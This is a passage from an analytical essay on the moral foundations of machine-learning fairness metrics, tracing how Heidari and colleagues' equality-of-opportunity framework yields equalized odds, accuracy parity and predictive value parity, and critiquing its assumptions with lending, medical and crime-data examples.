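Subtracting d shifts the whole distribution of A without changing its shape, and the shift is the same in every group. U therefore has the same distribution across groups exactly when A does. The Rawlsian condition reduces to this:

A is independent of Z given D.

So the moral argument for equalizing advantage doesn't affect which models pass. Someone who thinks fairness depends on what people receive, not on the gains and losses from errors, will use the same test, provided they agree about who is equally deserving.

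The size of D doesn't matter either. If we say that repayers should receive 0.9 and defaulters 0.3, we still compare repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters, so the result is still equalized odds. The same is true if we say that defaulters should receive 1 and repayers 0. The proof of Proposition 1 requires only that two applicants have the same D exactly when they have the same true label.

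This makes the framework easier to use, because a bank only has to decide whether all repayers deserve the same, not how much they deserve. But it also means that the condition can't rule out an absurd view about who deserves what if that view sorts people into the same categories as a sensible one.

Subtracting D matters if we compare the averages of whole groups. Group B has the lower average actual utility (0.38 against 0.56), but group A has the lower average advantage (−0.04 against 0.08), so a rule that gave priority to the worse-off group would favor a different group depending on which measure it used. The Rawlsian condition doesn't need the subtraction, though, and two of the original authors later dropped it in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023), which directly compares the expected benefits of equally deserving people.

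### One template for several metrics

With the subtraction gone, the metrics differ only in what must be equal and among whom:

| Metric | What must be equal across groups (A) | Among whom (same D) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Chance of a positive prediction | Everyone |
| Equalized odds | Chance of a positive prediction | People with the same true label |
| Accuracy parity | Chance of an error | Everyone |

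Ritov and colleagues had already published this template in 2017 under the name conditional parity. In their example, a woman accuses a consulting firm of discrimination because it treats her differently from men in the same position. By making that comparison, she implicitly accepts that the firm may treat people in other positions differently, for example by paying senior staff more. Ritov and colleagues show that statistical parity and equalized odds are instances of the template without using any theory of equality of opportunity. Heidari and colleagues add a moral interpretation, in which the variable held fixed represents what people are accountable for. The algebra does not establish whether adding this interpretation amounts to deriving the metrics from a moral principle.

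The interpretation can at least clarify what people disagree about. Ritov and colleagues discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Comparing all applicants, as statistical parity does, suggests bias against women. But women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and an analysis that took department into account found a small bias in their favor. In the framework's terms, people who draw opposite conclusions from these figures may disagree about whether applicants are accountable for their choice of department.

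The three propositions don't use the accountability features W, even though the framework begins by separating them from the arbitrary ones. In each one, D is either the true label or a constant. Conditional statistical parity fits the original idea better because it compares approval rates among people who share certain legitimate attributes. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates it with a model that selects two men but only one of two women, although all four have the same education level and job experience. If education and experience determine what an applicant should receive, the four have the same D and the model violates the Rawlsian condition. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) similarly sorts people into bins by a numerical measure of effort and compares the groups' average risk scores within each bin.

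The metric that Hardt and colleagues named equal opportunity only partly fits the template. It compares only people who would repay, so it applies the condition at D = 1 but not at D = 0. The Rawlsian condition covers every level of D, so it also requires defaulters in both groups to have the same chance of an undeserved loan.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites the framework as the moral grounding for equal true positive rates. Proposition 1 implies equal true positive rates, but it supports a stricter metric. To justify requiring only equal true positive rates, we must also assume that only people who would repay have a legitimate claim and that the consequences for everyone else can be ignored. Baumann and colleagues state this premise explicitly and think there are good reasons to dispute it.

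### A medical example that gives a different metric

Heidari and colleagues illustrate statistical parity with an invasive medical examination. Being examined is worth 1 to a patient who has the suspected disease and −1 to one who doesn't, and these values are reversed for not being examined. The paper assumes that all patients have the same effort-based utility, the maximum of 1.

These numbers don't produce statistical parity. Let Y = 1 mean that the patient has the disease and Ŷ = 1 that the model sends them for the examination. Actual utility is 1 when the decision is correct and −1 when it is wrong, whichever way it is wrong:

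A = 1 − 2(Ŷ − Y)², so U = A − 1 = −2(Ŷ − Y)².

A correct decision gives an advantage of 0 and a wrong one gives −2. Since D is the same for everyone, the Rawlsian condition requires wrong decisions to be equally common in each group, which is accuracy parity.

Suppose, using the numbers from the bank example, that 60 of 100 patients in one group and 30 of 100 in the other have the disease. The model selects 56 patients in the first group and 38 in the second for examination, and is wrong about 20 patients in each group. Then 20% of each group gets an advantage of −2, so the condition holds even though the examination rates are unequal. A perfect model would also satisfy the condition, while selecting 60 patients in one group and 30 in the other. Deriving statistical parity would require the examination to be worth the same to sick and healthy patients, which is implausible for an invasive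 procedure and contradicts the utilities in the example.

Heidari and colleagues conclude that this example calls for equalized odds, meaning that Black and white patients with the disease should have the same chance of receiving the examination, and those without it should have the same chance of avoiding the examination.

This doesn't affect the proof of Proposition 2, because the example doesn't meet its assumption that A = Ŷ. But it does reveal a difficulty in applying the framework. Heidari and colleagues say that all patients deserve the maximum utility, and also that patients deserve the examination if and only if they have the disease. Given the utilities in the example, these are the same moral view. Yet the framework gives accuracy parity if we measure benefits in utility, since D is then constant, and equalized odds if we measure them in examinations, since then D = Y and A = Ŷ.

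The hospital can satisfy accuracy parity but violate equalized odds, for example if all 20 mistakes in one group are missed diseases and all 20 in the other are needless examinations. People who fully agree about what each patient deserves could therefore still disagree about whether the hospital is fair, because they measure the benefit differently.

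## Deriving predictive value parity

Predictive value parity compares people with the same prediction, so it fits the template only if those people count as equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues ensure this by setting D = Ŷ. At the bank, applicants then deserve a loan exactly when the model predicts they will repay.

The Rawlsian condition rules this out because it doesn't let D depend on the model's output. The objection is purely moral. Setting D = Ŷ would work algebraically, but an applicant could then stop deserving a loan just because the bank changed its model.

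Heidari and colleagues therefore turn to Roemer's rank condition. In their machine learning version, D may depend on anything, including the model, and Π is a person's rank in their group's distribution of D. The condition is:

P(U ≤ u | Z = z, Π = π) = P(U ≤ u | Z = z′, Π = π) for all groups z and z′, every rank π from 0 to 1 and every u.

### Proposition 4

Proposition 4 assumes that A = Y and D = Ŷ, the reverse of the assumptions behind equalized odds. The true label now represents what a person receives, and the prediction represents what they should receive.

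The proof begins by removing the ranks. Since Ŷ takes only two values, Heidari and colleagues reason, there can be only two ranks, one for each prediction. They therefore replace "the same rank" with "the same prediction":

P(Y − Ŷ ≤ u | Z = z, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Y − Ŷ ≤ u | Z = z′, Ŷ = ŷ).

From here, the proof is the same as the one for equalized odds, with Y and Ŷ swapped. The result is predictive value parity: approved applicants must be equally likely to repay across groups, and so must refused applicants. Only the step that removes the ranks is new, and the connection with Roemer depends on it.

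### Two predictions, but more than two ranks

That step fails if "rank" has Roemer's meaning. The bank refuses 44% of group A and 62% of group B, and refused applicants have the lowest D in their group. So at every rank between the 44th and 62nd percentiles, the applicant in group A has a loan and the one in group B does not. Roemer's measure treats these two applicants as equals because they have the same rank, but the model has made opposite predictions about them.

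This would be harmless if equal predictive values still guaranteed Roemer's condition, but they don't. Suppose the bank replaces its model with one that does satisfy predictive value parity:

| | Group A: approved | Group A: refused | Group B: approved | Group B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 54 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Would default | 6 | 34 | 2 | 68 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

In both groups, 90% of approved applicants would repay and 85% of refused applicants would default. But applicants with the same rank have different prospects of advantage:

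| Rank within group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 40% | Refused: 15% get 1, 85% get 0 | Refused: 15% get 1, 85% get 0 |
| 40% to 80% | Approved: 10% get −1, 90% get 0 | Refused: 15% get 1, 85% get 0 |
| Top 20% | Approved: 10% get −1, 90% get 0 | Approved: 10% get −1, 90% get 0 |

In the middle row, members of group A can only lose and members of group B can only gain. Their prospects match only if nobody loses or gains, so everyone approved in group A would repay and everyone refused in group B would default. Because the predictive values are equal across groups, the model's predictions would then have to be correct for everyone.

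The only other way to satisfy the condition is to approve the same share of each group, which removes the middle row. But two groups with equal approval rates and equal predictive values must also have equal base rates. Their confusion tables then have the same proportions, so the model satisfies all four metrics. At this bank, where the base rates are 60% and 30%, only a perfect model could meet Roemer's condition. The condition implies predictive value parity but is much stronger.

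This result depends on how we rank ties, because all applicants with the same prediction are tied, the situation Lefranc and colleagues warned about. Suppose a person's rank is the share of their group whose D is no higher than theirs. In the original bank example, refused applicants then have rank 0.44 in group A and 0.62 in group B, while approved applicants have rank 1 in both. The condition therefore compares only approved applicants across groups, which yields only half of the metric. If we instead rank each tied block at its midpoint, the ranks are 0.22 and 0.72 in group A and 0.31 and 0.81 in group B. Nobody then shares a rank with anyone in the other group, so the condition no longer restricts the bank.

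The proof works if we read rank as a count of the distinct levels of D, rather than of the people at or below each level. Applicants predicted to default are then on the first level and those predicted to repay are on the second, however many people are on each. Rank and prediction now carry the same information, and every step of the proof is valid. Heidari and colleagues probably had this reading in mind when they wrote that there are only two ranks.

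But this reading gives up Roemer's correction for differences between groups. The distribution of D is worse in group B because the model refuses 62% of its members, and counting levels doesn't adjust for this. It compares refused applicants in group B with refused applicants in group A, just as we would if Roemer had never proposed using ranks. What remains is the same template as before:

A is independent of Z given D, with A = Y and D = Ŷ.

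The only thing left of the move from Rawls to Roemer is permission for D to depend on the model.

Later versions of the derivation leave out the ranks without discussing the problem. *The Fairness Field Guide* presents the proof as one about luck egalitarianism, but it already conditions on the prediction in the first line. Loi and colleagues, who include two of the original authors, also derive the metric without ranks, but they start from a different principle.

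The *Field Guide* extends the result to calibration by replacing the yes-or-no prediction with a graded score. This avoids the ties but doesn't restore the connection. An applicant at the 70th percentile of group A might have a score of 0.8, while an applicant at the 70th percentile of group B has a score of 0.5. Even if both scores are exactly right, the first applicant has an 80% chance of repaying and the second has a 50% chance, so people of the same rank have different prospects.

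An accurate score would pass a weaker test that compares only average advantage, since Y minus the score averages zero at every rank. But a score that was too high by the same amount at every rank in both groups would also pass. Heidari and colleagues consider the full condition too strict for predictions that aren't yes-or-no.

### What Roemer's correction would ask of a lender

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) describes a procedure that keeps the correction. A university ranks applicants against others from the same circumstances, then admits the top candidates from each group. If a bank did this with the same percentile cutoff for groups A and B, it might lend to the top 47% of each.

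When a loan is the benefit, Roemer's idea leads toward statistical parity. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group, so if applicants of the same rank have the same chance of a loan, the groups must have the same approval rate. An imperfect model cannot satisfy both statistical parity and predictive value parity if base rates differ.

Khan and colleagues recommend the procedure for universities, which can develop the students they admit, but are more cautious about its use by banks, which need customers who will repay. They also point out that ranking people within groups does not determine how to choose between the best candidate in one group and the best in another.

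### Drunk drivers and an oral exam

Even if we read "rank" in the way that makes the proof valid, the proof gives a reason to use predictive value parity only where its two assumptions are plausible. Heidari and colleagues admit that D = Ŷ may sound odd, and defend it with the example of drunk driving. The law holds drivers who pose the same risk equally accountable and punishes them alike, though only some of them will cause an accident. Who causes one is mostly a matter of brute luck, and Heidari and colleagues think luck should not determine what people are accountable for.

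This is a good argument for judging people by their risk rather than by what happens to them, though the law does not follow it consistently. In many places, a drunk driver who kills someone faces a much longer sentence than one who gets home safely.

The drunk-driving example is a weaker argument for judging people by a model's prediction of their risk. A driver's risk comes from drinking and then driving, whether or not anyone has built a model. If a faulty model rated a sober driver as dangerous, nobody would conclude that the driver deserved punishment. The example therefore supports setting D equal to the actual risk, which a model may estimate well or badly. If D is the actual risk, it doesn't depend on the model, so the original reason for abandoning the Rawlsian condition no longer applies.

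The drunk-driving example supports only the first assumption, so Heidari and colleagues offer another in which they think both hold. An online course ends with a difficult oral exam. The instructors hold it every month, but a student who fails must wait a year to retake it. A model uses data on how students worked through the course materials to predict whether each would pass, and students use the prediction to decide when to take the exam. The students are African American or Asian, and the two groups study in different ways, so students with the same chance of passing may have very different data.

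A student here benefits from passing, and a prediction has no value in itself, so A = Y. Heidari and colleagues also find it plausible to hold students responsible for their chances, because the predictions are based on how they studied, so D = Ŷ. They conclude that students with the same prediction should be equally likely to pass, whatever their race.

The conclusion is appealing because a student may lose a year by relying on a "pass" prediction that is less trustworthy for their group. But we don't need D = Ŷ to explain what is wrong with that, since advice should be equally reliable for everyone who has to act on it.

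The assumption can also make earned success look undeserved. Suppose the model doesn't recognize one group's way of studying and predicts that a well-prepared student will fail. The student takes the exam anyway and passes. Then A = 1 and D = 0, so the framework counts the result as an undeserved gain of 1, though the student earned it and the only mistake was the model's. Predictive value parity could still reveal the problem, because an unusually large share of that group's "fail" predictions would be wrong, even though the moral justification for the metric misdescribes the student.

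In the example, if students in one group have less time to study because more of them have jobs, Roemer's measure would adjust for this by using ranks. Setting D = Ŷ and counting levels loses that adjustment.

### The assumptions at a bank

Lending is a harder case because the prediction decides who gets the money, rather than serving as advice. If D = Ŷ, any applicant the bank refuses did not deserve a loan by definition, so even an applicant who would have repaid cannot complain of being denied a loan they deserved.

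The assumption also implies that everyone the bank refuses is equally deserving, however close they came to approval. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) measured the effort each refused applicant would need to be approved, defined as the smallest feasible change, weighted by its difficulty. One applicant might need to earn $200 more and another $400 more. In mortgage data, refused women needed more effort than refused men, even when the model met standard fairness metrics. This doesn't refute D = Ŷ, because effort measures how hard approval is to reach rather than what someone deserves, but it shows that a single refusal category can hide a systematic difference between groups.

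The assumption that A = Y is even harder to accept, because it makes repayment the benefit, not the loan. Advantage becomes Y − Ŷ, which is the advantage used for equalized odds with its sign reversed:

| Applicant | Number in both groups | Advantage for equalized odds | Advantage for predictive value parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Would repay, refused | 18 | −1 | 1 |
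| Would default, approved | 22 | 1 | −1 |
| Would default, refused | 88 | 0 | 0 |

The 18 creditworthy people whom the original bank turned away are now the only ones who receive more than they supposedly deserve. Because the standard set-up treats Y as fixed in advance, the bank's choice of model can change only what people supposedly deserve, not what they receive.

This is partly defensible, because repaying a loan is better for the borrower than defaulting, which can ruin a credit record. In the original example, 14% of group A's borrowers would default, compared with 37% of group B's. Members of group B could reasonably complain that the bank's approvals expose them to more than twice the risk. This complaint requires only the premise that people the bank approves have an equal claim to be spared that risk, and that premise supports equal positive predictive values.

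No similar argument exists for the other half of the metric, because an applicant the bank refuses gets no benefit from the fact that they would have repaid.

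## The moral inputs the framework needs and what wrong ones cost

Before a bank can use any of these derivations, someone has to decide which features applicants are accountable for, whether repayment records reflect those features, and what a loan is worth to the person who gets it. Heidari and colleagues take the first decision as already made. They offer assumptions about the other two, which users of the framework have to check.

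### Who decides what people are accountable for

Heidari and colleagues think this question is outside the expertise of computer scientists and leave it to domain experts and the people the decisions affect. They also mention Roemer's proposal that societies should decide it democratically.

Roemer set out the proposal in a 1995 essay for Boston Review, using the example of who should pay when smokers get lung cancer. Society first lists the influences on smoking that it regards as beyond a person's control, perhaps age, ethnicity, gender and occupation, and then applies his rank measure. If the median 60-year-old white female professor has smoked for 8 years and the median 60-year-old Black male steelworker for 30, society should pay the same share of each one's medical costs.

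Roemer expects societies to make different lists of circumstances, with a shorter one in the United States than in Sweden. He calls the proposal political rather than metaphysical, because nobody has to work out what people really control. Lists can also grow as knowledge improves. Soon after it emerged that cigarette makers had long known nicotine was addictive, he thought that a biological tendency to addiction should count as a circumstance once doctors could measure it.

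The best policy depends heavily on the length of the list. Roemer (2009), in *How to equalize opportunities*, describes the two extremes. If everyone belongs to a single type, every difference between people counts as effort, and the best policy is the utilitarian one. If each person is a separate type, no difference counts as effort, and the best policy does as much as possible for the worst-off individual.

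The list of circumstances determines which groups a bank must compare. If zip code is a circumstance, comparing group A with group B is not enough. In a later article, Roemer counts 128 types that result from combining sex, race, urban or rural background, and four levels each of parental income and IQ. With that many types, our bank's 200 applicants would average fewer than two per type.

If a society chooses its list of circumstances democratically, the majority may benefit from keeping the list short. Whatever the list omits counts as effort, which is why the school-spending plan based only on parental education did so little to reduce racial inequality. Roemer reports that many Americans objected to treating race as a circumstance in university admissions but accepted treating socio-economic disadvantage as one, and that public universities in California and Texas changed their preferences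 accordingly. A model that followed this list could treat Black and white applicants from equally poor families very differently and still pass the framework's test. Under Roemer's procedure, a critic would have no grounds for saying that the society chose the wrong list.

Roemer himself thinks children are not responsible for what they do before an age of consent, which might be 16, so he counts everything in a person's life up to that age as a circumstance. This would include most school grades, which many employers and universities treat as a sign of merit.

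As a rule of thumb, he would also limit equal-opportunity policies to education and training, and award jobs on merit. For example, medical schools should equalize opportunities among applicants, but surgeons should be licensed strictly on skill, because patients' welfare matters more. By this rule, the salary decisions that Heidari and colleagues use as their running example would depend on merit.

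### When the label is wrong

Even if everyone agrees on the list, the true label may not reflect it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used health care algorithm that was meant to find patients with high needs but used the cost of their care as a stand-in for need. It favored white patients over Black patients. Setting D = Y here would imply that patients whose care had cost less deserved less help.

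The same thing can happen at the bank. Suppose it offers group B worse terms than group A, and 20 of group B's 70 defaulters would have repaid on group A's terms. The model approved 2 of those 20.

| Group B applicants | Number | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay on the terms offered | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Would repay only on group A's terms | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Would default on either | 50 | 12 | 24% |

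If people who would repay on group A's terms deserve a loan, then 50 members of group B deserve one. The bank approves 26 of them (52%), compared with 80% of the deserving applicants in group A. Equalized odds still holds in the bank's data, because the data count the 20 who would repay only on group A's terms as ordinary defaulters.

A fairer model would fail the test. To approve 80% of deserving applicants and 20% of the others in group B, the bank would have to approve 16 of the 20 and 10 of the 50. The measured false positive rate in group B would then be 26 out of 70, or 37%, compared with 20% in group A.

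All the labels here are recorded correctly. The 20 would default on the terms offered, so approving them on those terms could leave them in debt they cannot repay. It would be better to offer group B the same terms as group A, but the fairness metric evaluates only who gets approved.

In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), flipping some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data did. The group's true positive rate fell the most, and even weak label bias could have a sizable effect.

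*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows that a biased label can also hide the damage it does. The models mark which pixels of an image belong to an object and are scored on how well the marked area overlaps with the labeled one. The researchers corrupted the labels but kept clean copies for comparison. When they raised the corruption from 50% to 75% on a dataset of faces, the performance gap between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the clean ones.

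In practice there are no clean copies, so the researchers propose an audit that needs only the observed labels. It estimates how common errors are, whether they are concentrated in one group, and which direction they go. Such an audit might catch wrongly recorded labels, but it could not identify the 20 people in group B, because their defaults are real. To learn about them, the bank would need evidence of how people repay on different terms, which it could get by offering group A's terms to some members of group B.

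### Trusting the data or assuming the groups are alike

Without such evidence, a decision maker has to assume something about how the data relate to what people are really like. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) describe two common assumptions, which they call worldviews. The paper distinguishes the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision maker would ideally use, from the observed space, which contains the available measurements. For instance, a college might want to select for grit but have only survey results about it.

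The first worldview is "what you see is what you get". It holds that any two people are about as far apart in the measurements as they are in reality:

|d(p, q) − d̂(p̂, q̂)| ≤ ε for all people p and q,

where d is the true distance between them, d̂ is the measured one, and ε is small. The second worldview, "we're all equal", holds that the groups have almost the same distribution of the real qualities, whatever the measurements show. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African American students. Someone with the second worldview would treat a gap in these scores as a flaw in the test.

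The two worldviews support different procedures. If the measurements are reliable, treating people with similar measurements similarly gives similar decisions to people who really are similar. Friedler and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails when the decision is yes or no, because two nearly identical people can always fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. If the groups are really alike, giving them similar decisions keeps the process as a whole from separating them. But if they really differ, the same procedure discriminates against the group that is better at the task.

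Yeom and Tschantz apply these ideas to labels in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018). They distinguish the recorded outcome, Y, from the actual outcome, Y′. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, recorded reoffending will differ between groups even if actual reoffending doesn't. Under the first worldview, Y accurately reflects Y′, and under the second, Y′ has the same distribution in every group.

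*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that if recorded outcomes differ between groups, the records can't be accurate and the groups also alike. Both assumptions can be false, as in the altered loan example, where 60 people in group A and 50 in group B deserve a loan but the bank's records show 60 and 30. Trusting the records would overstate the difference between the groups, and assuming the groups are alike would ignore a real difference.

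In Heidari and colleagues' terms, someone who trusts the label has a reason to accept D = Y, but this alone is not enough to justify choosing equalized odds. Reuben Binns notes in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that calibration also suits someone who trusts the data.

The second worldview is weaker than the premise used to derive statistical parity. It says that equal shares of each group are deserving, whereas the derivation assumes that every individual is equally deserving. It can still give us a reason to look at approval rates. Suppose that 30 of group B's defaulters, rather than 20, would have repaid on group A's terms, so that 60 people in each group deserve a loan. A bank that treated equally deserving applicants the same in both groups would then approve equal shares of each group. This bank approves 56% and 38%, so we know it has violated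 the Rawlsian condition even if we can't identify any of the 30. Equal approval rates wouldn't prove that the bank was fair, though, because it could still select carelessly within one group, as Hardt and colleagues warned.

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ but decision makers should treat them as if they didn't, because the differences come from things like poor schools. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. They connect the choice of worldview with Roemer's point about when to level the playing field. A college that sees admission as the time to level it should assume the groups are equal, while one that wants to reward only what applicants have done for themselves may be right to trust the data.

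### When injustice calls for statistical parity

The two readings differ morally because one is a belief about the facts and the other is a view about what to do when the facts are unjust. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate them by adding an earlier stage. People have innate potential, their lives turn it into realized abilities, and decision makers then measure those abilities. Measurement bias enters at the last step, after "life's bias" has already given groups with the same potential different abilities.

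An example from Binns illustrates the difference between measurement bias and life's bias. Suppose women have worse repayment records than men. If this is because lenders let men pay late, the records have measurement bias. If it is because women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder, the records are accurate and the difference comes from life's bias.

Hertweck and colleagues do not think all of life's bias is unjust. According to one view they discuss, parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the custom is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. They therefore consider requiring statistical parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. They then argue that even this rule is wrong, giving a counterexample to each direction.

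In the first, two groups have the same natural risk of a severe disorder present from birth. Discrimination has kept mothers in one group poor, so more of them live near factories whose pollution causes the disorder. Prenatal therapy cures it but leaves the child with recurrent migraines. A perfect predictor would select patients from the disadvantaged group at a higher rate, which violates statistical parity. But nobody has a reason to complain, because every child who needs the therapy gets it and every other child avoids the migraines. Changing the selections to equalize the rates would harm some children without helping any.

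As with the invasive examination, A = Ŷ is false here because the therapy is good for some patients and bad for others. Hertweck and colleagues anticipate the objection that this makes their case special. They reply that many real decisions are similar, such as admission to a very demanding university, which can harm a student who isn't ready for it. If they are right, the assumption A = Ŷ will often fail outside medicine too.

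The second counterexample concerns drones that rescue people after a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other in the suburbs. A drone is more likely to save someone in the city, so a model that maximizes rescues sends most drones there, and city residents might be ten times as likely to survive. The groups may have settled this way without any injustice. Hertweck and colleagues still think fairness calls for statistical parity, because everyone has an equal claim to rescue, though they would balance this against the number of lives saved. They find this example less decisive than the first.

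The framework of Heidari and colleagues inspired the example, which fits the premise that D is the same for everyone. But strictly, the example supports equal chances of rescue rather than equal chances of getting a drone. Drones sent to the suburbs succeed less often, so suburban residents would still be less likely to survive if the number of flights per person were equal.

Hertweck and colleagues conclude that knowing the causes of a group difference is not enough to decide whether to require statistical parity. They suggest also looking at how predictions distribute utility, which requires knowing what the decisions are worth to people.

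### What a decision is worth

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, use the value of decisions to choose between metrics. They choose an interpretation of fairness that suits the context, then find a metric that captures what matters on that interpretation. They argue that auditors cannot avoid the choice by reporting every metric, since someone still has to judge whether the results are acceptable. They also think that handing the choice to a panel of experts leaves open how the experts should justify it.

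For loans, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use Rawls's idea that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. They cite simulations in which lenders who aimed for equal approval rates gave a disadvantaged group many loans that its members couldn't repay. In a substantial number of runs, the harm from these defaults outweighed the benefit of wider access to credit. Because default is the worst outcome for applicants, they recommend equal false positive rates. In medical diagnosis, where missing a disease may be the worst outcome, they would look at false negatives instead.

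This argument has a gap, because equal false positive rates don't produce equal harm when one group has more defaulters. Our bank's false positive rate is 20% in both groups, but 14 of every 100 applicants in group B receive a loan and default, compared with 8 in group A. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that the welfare of the worst-off group matters more to a Rawlsian than equality does, and say that a lender could try to maximize that group's financial position directly.

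### The experiment with crime data

Heidari and colleagues had already tried something similar. Their measure of fairness is the average utility of whichever group is worse off:

F(h) = min over groups z of the average of u in group z.

They then look for the model with the highest F among those whose prediction error stays below a chosen limit.

They tested this on data about 1,994 US communities, each described by 101 features such as average family income and the number of police officers per person. They used linear regression to predict the rate of violent crime, but reversed the scale, so y runs from 0 for the most violent community to 1 for the safest, and ŷ is the predicted level of safety. Such predictions might influence policing, property values and investment. The protected group consisted of communities where Black, Hispanic and Asian residents together made up more than half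 the population.

The utility functions have the form A − D, with a different formula for each group:

- Majority-white communities: u = (1 + 0.5ŷy) − 0.5ŷ
- Majority-nonwhite communities: u = (1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ) − y

For comparison, they used an earlier method that maximizes the average of ŷ − y under the same kind of error limit. This method is known to control residual differences, which are gaps between groups in how far the model overestimates or underestimates safety. Residual differences are the regression counterparts of gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

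As Heidari and colleagues loosened the error limit, their method produced higher utility for the worse-off group but also larger residual differences. The baseline quickly reduced residual differences to zero but left the worse-off group with very low utility. Heidari and colleagues conclude that using a fairness measure whose moral assumptions don't hold can have "devastating consequences" for a disadvantaged group's welfare.

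The comparison only weakly supports this conclusion. Heidari and colleagues' method maximizes the worse-off group's utility and the baseline doesn't, so their method predictably scores better on that measure, just as the baseline does on residual differences. The result also depends on the utility functions, which they say they made up for illustration. These functions base desert on actual safety in majority-nonwhite communities but on predicted safety in majority-white ones.

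The formulas also have an odd consequence, which is easiest to see at the extremes:

| Actual safety (y) | Predicted safety (ŷ) | Utility, majority-white | Utility, majority-nonwhite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If predictions are accurate (ŷ = y), utility is 1 − 0.5y(1 − y) in a majority-white community and 1 + y + 3y² in a majority-nonwhite one. Because the first is at most 1 and the second is at least 1, the majority-white group is worse off whatever the crime rates. Predictions don't have to be perfect for this to hold, because a majority-nonwhite community's utility falls below 1 only if its predicted safety is under 0.2.

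This probably explains the baseline's poor score. The baseline raises predicted safety, which these formulas count as a benefit to majority-nonwhite communities and a harm to majority-white ones. For a community with y = 0.8, raising ŷ by 0.1 adds 0.44 to utility if the community is majority-nonwhite and subtracts 0.01 if it is majority-white. Unless the published formulas contain a mistake, the "disadvantaged group" that did badly under the baseline was most likely the majority-white one, in which case the experiment is not evidence that the baseline harms minorities.

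Another problem is that the measure no longer compares people who made the same effort. Roemer's usual max-min formula finds the worse-off group at each effort rank and then averages over ranks. Heidari and colleagues average over ranks first and then find the worse-off group. Roemer lists this version as an alternative in his 2002 progress report and expresses no strong preference between the two. Heidari and colleagues chose it because it is easier to compute, and they point out that it also doesn't require specifying D.

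The two versions agree if the same group is worse off at every rank, but otherwise they can favor different models:

| | Group A: low / high effort | Group B: low / high effort | Lower of the group averages | Average of the lower value at each rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 / 12 | 5 / 7 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Model 2 | 4 / 7 | 4 / 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Model 2 gives people with the same effort the same utility in both groups, so it achieves equality of opportunity exactly. Under Model 1, people who make little effort get a utility of 0 in group A and 5 in group B, while people who make a lot of effort get 12 in group A and 7 in group B. Model 2 scores better under Roemer's usual formula, but Model 1 scores better under the measure used in the experiment.

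## Fair equality of chances as a single principle

In September 2019, Michele Loi and Hoda Heidari, two of the framework's four authors, drafted a successor to it with the philosopher Anders Herlitz. Loi and colleagues published the final version online in November 2023 and in print in 2024. It replaces the Rawlsian and luck egalitarian conditions with one principle, fair equality of chances, and drops the assumption that only accountability can justify unequal treatment.

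### Unjust outcomes and unfair procedures

The theory applies to what Rawls called imperfect procedures, which aim at a result that we can define in advance but cannot guarantee it. A criminal trial is an example, since it should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but even careful courts make mistakes. Elections don't fit this definition because justice doesn't require any particular candidate to win. Prediction-based lending resembles a trial if there is a fact about who should get a loan.

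When an imperfect procedure makes a mistake, someone gets an outcome they don't deserve, which Loi and colleagues call unjust. But they don't think every unjust outcome makes the procedure unfair. If it did, no imperfect procedure could be fair, and we couldn't distinguish a court that makes occasional mistakes about everyone from one whose wrongful convictions are mostly of people of a particular race.

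Suppose a court acquits innocent people more often if they were born on an odd date. Loi and colleagues count birthdays as luck, which they define as anything other than social group or desert that affects what people get. Luck is neutral if it doesn't favor any social group among equally deserving people, and a procedure that depends on neutral luck can be fair.

The idea of neutral luck comes from Lefranc and colleagues, who thought such luck could be compatible with justice. Loi and colleagues disagree. In their view, a court that convicts an innocent person because of a birthday does that person an injustice, even if its procedure is fair.

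Justice and fairness can therefore conflict. A court that decided verdicts by lottery would be fair to every group but would convict many innocent people, while a court that made as few mistakes as possible would still be unfair if those mistakes mostly harmed people of one race.

### The condition

The principle has three variables, which correspond roughly to those of the 2019 framework:

| Variable | Meaning | In the 2019 framework | In a trial |
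|---|---|---|---|
| J, the justifier | How much a person deserves the benefit | Effort-based utility, D | Guilt or innocence |
| G, the group | A socially salient group whose membership doesn't justify inequality | Morally arbitrary features, Z | Race |
| U, the utility | The benefit or harm the person receives | Actual utility, A | Acquittal or conviction |

(U previously stood for advantage, A − D. Here nothing is subtracted.)

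This theory uses "deserve" more broadly than usual, to cover whatever justifies unequal outcomes in a given context, such as need, responsibility or a person's contribution. A group is socially salient if being seen as a member affects many kinds of social interaction, as it does with race but not with birthdays.

A procedure satisfies fair equality of chances when

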